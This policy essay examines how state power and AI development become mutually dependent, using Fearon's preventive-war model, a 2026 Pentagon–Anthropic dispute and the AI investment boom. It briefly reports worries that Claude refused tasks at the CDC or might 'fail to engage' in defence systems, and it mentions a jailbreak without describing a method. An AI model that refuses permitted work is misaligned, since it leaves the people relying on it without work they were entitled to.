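# How dependence on advanced AI for economic and military power could lead to war or stagnation

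## How AI and state power become dependent on each other

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly affects how states raise revenue, gather intelligence and prepare for war. Governments buy much of this AI from frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which develop the most capable models. These companies in turn need governments for building permits, electricity, favourable chip export rules and public contracts. Coupling is a mutual dependence in which a state's economic or military strength relies on AI, AI development relies on the state, and trouble in one spreads to the other.

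Dependence on advanced AI could give states so much to lose by abandoning their rivalry that it ends in a severe war. It could also leave societies stuck, with little progress or with rulers nobody can remove. Dependence alone does not lead to either outcome, since states also came to rely on railways, oil and electricity, with very different results. Working out what else has to happen requires a few ideas from economics and the study of war.

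### How dependence builds up

An intelligence agency might buy an AI system to translate intercepted messages because it is faster and cheaper than the agency's linguists, even without pressure from rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same advantages to drive adoption across whole economies. They argue that a large collection of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce, so national power would depend more on access to AI chips and less on population.

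The agency then adjusts. It recruits engineers instead of linguists, budgets for the lower cost per message, and its commanders plan on having a translation within minutes. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes this second step for organisations that let AI agents write their software. Such an organisation may already depend on one platform for its programs and one provider for its servers. If it also fits its tests, tools, knowledge bases and staff skills to particular AI models, it comes to depend on outsiders to make new software too. The paper calls this software production lock-in. The concept describes how an organisation can become dependent, but doesn't show how many have gone that far.

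In the third step the old way of working disappears. The linguists retire, the language school closes, and after some years the agency could not quickly return to human translation, however much it spent. Hardware can be hard to replace too. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), replacing a chip may require rewriting software and retraining engineers, even where a substitute nominally exists. How hard it is to switch therefore depends on market share, but also on stockpiles and the time needed to approve a replacement and build new capacity.

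In the fourth step, a rival responds. Once a hostile agency has bought a similar system, an agency that gives up its own falls behind rather than returning to its old position. How much it loses by doing so now depends on what somebody else does, which is not true of most useful tools.

Dependence also gives leverage to whichever side would lose less by ending the relationship. Governments can restrict exports, block investments or impose sanctions, while companies can decide which customers to serve first and which countries to serve at all. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a 2021 dispute in which the Australian government wanted platforms to pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement.

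Most governments have, or will have, a weaker bargaining position than Australia's. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and no other country has a model in the top fifty. Nearly all other countries rent access, so a supplier state can attach conditions to continued service, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has accepted such terms from the United States.

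Coupling can become lock-in, a condition in which abandoning a course of action would bring such large losses that the parties continue even if most would prefer to stop. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the word more strictly, to mean a past choice that puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The looser meaning fits states better, since a government can nearly always leave if it accepts large enough losses. The United States, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have all supported new chip fabrication and packaging capacity, which is evidence that governments will spend money to loosen such ties. But loosening them may take a long time, and a rival may not wait.

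### Market race and security race

Two kinds of competition speed up these steps. In a market race, companies compete for customers, investors and staff under laws that a government can enforce, and the loser goes out of business or finds a buyer. In a security race, states compete for relative power with no authority above them, and the loser may have to take orders from the winner. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought a race involving a private company was unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict. It might do so indirectly, because each kind of race gives participants in the other a reason to hurry.

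A company's product can alarm a foreign government. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The paper adds that a rival can be alarmed even if the company and the state aren't closely linked, as long as it believes they are.

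Companies also influence governments by using the fear of a foreign state to ask for lighter rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Advising the US government on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and argued that AI laws in individual US states might undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override such state laws. Announcing a hearing that spring, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with European-style regulation. If the companies get the rules they want and speed up, the Chinese government has a new reason to respond.

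China has followed a similar pattern. In 2018, Xi Jinping called for the country to take the lead in core AI technologies. In July 2023, Chinese regulators issued final rules for generative AI that dropped the draft's blanket advance licensing requirement but kept content rules, security assessments and algorithm filing requirements.

Abiri opposes deregulation, and his quotations show what people argued but don't establish that those arguments decided the rules. He grants that the evidence on China is more circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in private. The argument also doesn't always succeed. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the measure never became law.

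### The security dilemma

States can end up in a security race without any of them wanting one. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic treatment of the idea, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. This can happen even when no state is greedy, because each government sees the other's preparations, cannot be sure what they are for, and increases its own.

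*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* identifies two circumstances that ease the dilemma: defending is easier than attacking, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Whether AI favours attack or defence is disputed, but its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and an outside observer sees the same data centre either way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

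Still, a security dilemma explains an arms race better than it explains a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is destructive, two states that foresee its likely result should both prefer to agree on something close to that result. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything, and war would do each of them damage worth a fifth of what is at stake. Each would then prefer any share above 30 per cent to fighting, so any split between 30:70 and 70:30 would suit both. Fear and suspicion do not remove those splits, so an explanation of war must also show what prevents the two sides from agreeing on one or keeping to it.

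Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. The first is that states may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan understood the military balance better than Russia did, but could not prove its assessment without revealing how it planned to win. The second explanation applies even when both sides are well informed.

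### Why a power shift can lead to war

A power shift is a change over time in which side would probably win a war. It creates a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The declining state may then choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

In Fearon's model of this reasoning, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as territory or influence. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + Δ. The winner keeps everything from then on. Both states value the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1, so receiving 1 in every period forever has a present value of 1/(1 − δ). War harms the declining state as much as losing a share c of the stake in every period would.

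If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p − c) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the rising state can try to buy it off, but the most it can hand over in the current period is the whole stake, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state is stronger and will offer only as much as it takes to make war unattractive, which is 1 − p − Δ − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

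Setting the first expression above the second, multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves a short condition. The declining state prefers war now when

δΔ > (1 − δ)(p + c).

The left side is the loss that the shift will bring the declining state, period after period, and the right side is the most that the rising state can do to make up for it in the one period before it becomes strong. The formula holds while c is below 1 − p − Δ. Above that, the declining state would give up everything in later periods rather than fight.

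If δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and dividing by 0.9 gives a threshold for Δ of about 0.078. Fighting now is worth 3 to the declining state. With a shift of 0.05, waiting can be worth as much as 3.25, so peace remains possible. With a shift of 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

In the second case, a deal exists that would leave both states better off than war. If the rising state kept 60 per cent of the stake for ever and left 40 per cent, the declining state would get 4 instead of the 3 it can expect from war, and the rising state would get 6 instead of 5 less its own costs. But one period later the rising state could demand 90 per cent and get it, and both sides know this today. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

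The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same shift of 0.2 arrived in four steps of 0.05, each step would be too small to meet the condition for war, and the rising state could avoid war by making concessions. Greater patience lowers the threshold for war. Reducing δ to 0.8 raises it from 0.078 to 0.175, because a government that cares less about the future has less reason to fight over it.

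How large a shift it takes to cause a war depends on details that no one can observe directly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses the same mechanism, but in its model war destroys a fraction d of the stake whoever wins, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps what war would have destroyed. For very patient states, a shift of Δ then leads to war when Δ(1 − d) > d. With d = 0.2, the shift would have to exceed 0.25, so the shift of 0.2 that caused a war in Fearon's version could pass peacefully. Large, rapid shifts are dangerous in both models, but neither model gives a threshold that could be applied to a real rivalry.

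German leaders accepted a serious risk of general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the motive to act before Russia grew stronger made German leaders more willing to risk war, probably in combination with other causes, but did not produce the war by itself.

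AI could make the feared shift in power large and fast. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, draws the same conclusion from Fearon's argument and emphasizes the commitment problem most.

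There are good reasons to doubt that Δ is so large, or that governments think it is. Abiri cites figures from 2025 according to which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and a lead that shrinks so quickly is a poor reason to start a war. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, doubt that an attack could reliably eliminate a rival's programme, and see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons also affect whether an attack would be worth the risk. But Rendall and colleagues think states might take that risk if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

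A rising state could try to make its promises believable. In Fearon's model, it may even gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers once did when they compensated each other for conquests. Patell and Guest look for modern equivalents and find two obstacles. Penalties that would deter a government from breaking its word today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims may have changed by then. A rival that is certain the United States will gain such power and wants to use it probably can't be completely reassured. Real rivals are less certain, and a modest increase in their confidence in American promises might be enough to keep them from attacking.

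War can also become attractive when no shift in power is expected. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if it expects permanently deterring an enemy to be a greater burden than a war to remove it. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that keeping up with the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### Stagnation and entrenchment

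A country can avoid war and still end up badly off, which is Eisenhower's second possibility. Stagnation is a long period in which living standards, productivity or technology hardly improve. Entrenchment means that those who hold power can no longer be replaced or corrected. Either can happen without the other, since voters may keep dismissing governments through decades of flat incomes, and a dictatorship's economy may grow quickly. Writers on humanity's long-term future often mention the two together, as in the definition of existential risk that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt, which covers technological or social stagnation as well as dystopia.

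AI could entrench those who already hold power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a dictator who no longer needs soldiers willing to put down an uprising, because the army and police are drones and robots designed for total loyalty. The paper also considers how accelerating growth could entrench a leading country. Under steady growth, a country that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead, but if growth accelerates, the leader reaches each faster stage first and its proportional lead widens. Firms can also entrench themselves in more ordinary ways. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market.

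Competition affects both conditions, and more of it is not always better. If it is too strong, rival states may spend so much on their militaries that civilian investment suffers, and their leaders may use the permanent emergency to silence critics. If it is too weak, rulers lose little by blocking new techniques, and nobody at home or abroad can make them change course. If it is badly directed, people may compete hard for official favour or a share of existing wealth, so their effort produces little growth and the winners can buy lasting protection.

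### The choice of cases

Nine cases illustrate these ideas. Five come from the present AI competition, and each shows a different part of the dependence between AI and state power: a government's dealings with its AI companies, an investment boom that growth has come to rely on, controls on the chips that rivals need, AI advice to leaders in a military crisis, and a proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. These five are still unfolding, so they can reveal pressures but not final results.

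The four historical cases have known endings and differ in how strong the competition was and what it was for. Studying only arms races that ended in war would have made war seem the natural result. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and their case also raises the question of how often arms races end in war. The Soviet economy slowed under intense military competition. Tokugawa Japan faced hardly any foreign rivals for two and a half centuries. Oil states show what may happen to politics when a government no longer depends on its citizens' work for revenue.

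Even so, nine cases cannot establish how often dependence would lead to war or stagnation, though a case can show that it could happen and sometimes what prevented it. The cases were not chosen at random, they differ in many ways besides competition, and no earlier technology did intellectual work in place of people. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) also reason from historical cases in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, and they warn that their judgements concern the direction of an effect, not its size. Identifying the mechanism is also hard. Powell notes that when states hold private information, almost any behaviour may be consistent with some informational explanation, so one may ultimately have to judge which explanation fits a set of cases better.

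## The US government and its AI companies in 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help it adopt AI. Less than eight months later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The military then had to remove a model its staff were relying on in a war with Iran. The dispute is unusually direct evidence of how much a state can come to depend on one AI company, and of what the state can do to that company.

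### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company passed an 18-month security review, and from March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputed these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

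In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a new AI strategy. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

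Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of national security systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, and obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

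Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced the government-wide ban, and about an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation, giving the military up to six months to switch. Hegseth also told every company that works for the military to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal papers followed on 3 March and cited two laws Congress had written with foreign threats in mind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly used one of them against any company. It had used the other once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

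The two sides nevertheless kept talking. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use it.

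### Why two courts disagreed

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the bans but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the military obtained "vital AI technology" in wartime. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

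The rulings differ largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law Lin applied covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that Congress had covert acts in mind, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter, as the National Law Review explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to ETV Bharat's *US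 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the definitions cannot explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had accepted the two restrictions for two years, praised Claude and raised no security concern until the quarrel became public. The bans came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The appeals court thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. That account is hard to accept in full, given Michael's memo. But Lin was also judging broader measures, including the order to contractors to cut all ties, which the government conceded it had no legal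 authority to issue.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know a system will work in battle before depending on it, and nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse to do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas found it reasonable to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it cannot easily do without keeps control over lawful uses.

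Anthropic could answer that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The company also had no way to interfere in an operation, because once it has delivered a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but staff there were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the government could now apply the same label to any contractor that insisted on lawful terms that officials disliked.

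The Pentagon has good reason to stop buying Claude if it fears an unexpected refusal, and Lin never doubted that it could. But that fear is a poor reason to ban Claude from civilian agencies or to make contractors boycott the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It objected that the judges had extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, though the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge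 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### What it took to replace Claude

In early March, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave commanders 180 days to remove them, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. She would consider exceptions only for critical missions with no workable alternative. The head of one government contractor thought replacing a system and certifying the new one could take 12 to 18 months.

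The Pentagon's move to drop Claude first took up staff time. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers faced losing the AI agents they had built, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others put off the change because they expected a settlement. Palantir had a larger job because it supplies Maven Smart Systems, a platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows were made with Claude's coding tool, people familiar with the software told Reuters for *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model inside it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* calls this kind of dependence software production lock-in.

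On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline. But people familiar with the department's AI told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

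Even if the last uses ended only in October, the switch was much faster than the contractor had estimated, partly because other companies had comparable models ready. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google and xAI also signed contracts. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. In March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

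One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from missing tools, since GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they no longer used Claude and move their coding, document review and proposal writing to other models.

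Anthropic depended little on the Pentagon's business, because the agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Losing other customers was a much more serious threat. More than a hundred businesses asked the company what the designation meant for them, and Anthropic told the California court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government's leverage therefore came mainly from companies that wanted to keep their own federal contracts. But the injunction limited the damage, and by the time of the September ruling Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion.

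### Control over new models

The government also gained influence over when companies release their models. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies then had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. The order states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this clause the most important in the text. By the end of June, the government had nonetheless interfered with model releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI.

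On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It criticises officials for applying no formal test or agreed threshold, and says that, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, outsiders could not tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked.

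The legal basis was doubtful too. US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this can cover answers a model has not yet produced. The government might have had a clearer basis if model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had their own category on the list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

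Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system, because the June order cites no law that would allow one. But courts act only when somebody sues, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

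In early August the administration reportedly completed its framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The two cases in June support that description, but they do not yet amount to a settled system.

Anthropic also cooperated with the government voluntarily. Before it offered Mythos outside the company, it briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Anthropic stayed in frequent contact with agencies about Mythos while it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

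China's government claims broader power over its companies, and does so in advance. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls for regular coordination between companies, universities, research institutes and the defence industry, and for the use of AI in military command and equipment. The National Intelligence Law, passed the same year, requires all organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Official texts are better evidence of what the leadership wants than of how much companies deliver. Still, a Chinese company that refused the army's terms would have little hope of a court victory over the government like the one Anthropic won in California.

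That difference matters a lot to an American company, but perhaps less to officials in Beijing. They have seen the US government threaten to compel an AI company to serve the military and then decide whether foreigners could use its models. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may be alarmed by ties that it only believes exist, and their point applies even more strongly when some of the ties are real.

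### Could either side still leave?

The Pentagon left Anthropic within about seven months, so it was not locked in to the company. But it did not cut back on AI. In September one official had told staff not to bring any work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

That is weak evidence of lock-in to AI in general. The military's leaders wanted more AI, so nobody found out how hard it would be to stop using it. The return to Excel in March suggests that older methods still worked for some tasks, though slowly. Going without AI entirely during the Iran war would surely have been harder, and it will become harder everywhere as staff who know the older methods leave. Stronger evidence would be a case in which commanders wanted to use less AI, perhaps after a serious failure, and could not.

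Companies also have some freedom. Anthropic turned down the military's terms and remained a very valuable business. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and there is disagreement about how far their contracts limit what it can do. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". When several companies can do the same job, one company's restraint may change who supplies the military without changing what the military does. Declining a contract also doesn't exempt a company from export controls.

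The government's strong position depends on those companies having models of similar quality. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, because the lead in AI can change from month to month. If one company kept a large lead, dropping it would leave the armed forces with weaker AI, perhaps weaker than a rival's. In April 2026, officials already had a reason not to break completely with a company that the Pentagon had declared a security risk in March, because they were discussing Mythos with it.

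## The AI investment boom and the economies that rely on it

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic within months because other companies had comparable models ready. A government that wanted its whole economy to rely less on AI would find that harder, because AI investment now supports economic growth, share prices and the exports of several Asian countries. Economists disagree about how large that support is. The larger it is, the harder it would be for a government to let the boom slow down.

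### Where the money comes from

In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Google's parent company Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, but not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

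The companies have paid for most of this from their own earnings, but they are running short of spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after capital spending. The combined figure for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell to $7 billion in one quarter of 2026, the lowest in a decade, according to The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026). By late October, free cash flow was negative at both Alphabet and Meta.

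A company can make money and still have negative free cash flow. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in cash, 30 per cent more than before, yet its free cash flow shrank to $1.2 billion because it spent nearly everything on new buildings and equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Such a company can restore its free cash flow by building less, unless it has already committed the money.

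Large technology companies are increasingly committing themselves to future spending. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Alphabet's share exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had promised more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that had not yet begun and that it would pay off over as long as 30 years. The count includes some consumer hardware and content licences but excludes existing debts and leases already in force.

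Other companies need outside money sooner. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capital projects in the year to May 2026, while its operations brought in $32 billion. On 19 November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in an initial public offering by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Within days its shares fell below $83, and by 1 December they had recovered to about $111, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

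Some of the money also circulates within the industry through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. This raises the supplier's sales, but those sales are a poor guide to whether anyone outside the industry will pay for the AI.

### How much growth comes from AI

The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in technology and software. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, cites estimates that AI contributed roughly one percentage point to growth in 2025. Such figures differ partly because economists disagree about what counts as AI investment and how to treat imports.

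Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces. Suppose an American company buys a server for $100, of which $80 goes to manufacturers abroad. Statisticians record $100 of investment and subtract $80 of imports, so American GDP rises by $20. Leaving out the subtraction makes the purchase's contribution to American GDP look five times as large as it was.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), calculates AI's contribution to GDP growth. It multiplies each category's share of GDP by its growth, so a category that makes up 1 per cent of GDP and grows by 5 per cent in a quarter adds 0.05 percentage points in that quarter, or about 0.2 points at an annual rate. The paper adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then deducts net imports of computers and parts. It gives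 those imports a reduced weight because consumers buy some of them.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 and that net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending added about 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after subtracting 0.45 for them. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent that quarter, so AI accounted for 56 per cent of growth before subtracting imports and 35 per cent after.

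The choice of categories also matters, though less. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, calculated AI's share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share was 50 per cent under a broad definition that includes medical instruments and photocopiers, 44 per cent counting only computers and software, and 36 per cent after also subtracting imports. Knightley settled on about a third because some of the remaining computers and software have nothing to do with AI.

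The newest figures could still change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. It raised its figure for investment mainly because of revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Statisticians subtract imported AI equipment from GDP only to cancel equipment they have already counted as investment. A Russian brokerage estimated that these imports took about 1.5 points off growth that quarter, and Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back.

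Figures that subtract imports are a better measure of what the United States would lose directly if the boom ended, but they leave out what the countries exporting those goods would lose. Asian countries supply around 60 per cent of American imports of AI-related products, according to the BIS, and those sales helped Southeast Asian economies grow through 2025. Countries with little influence over how much American companies spend therefore also depend on the boom.

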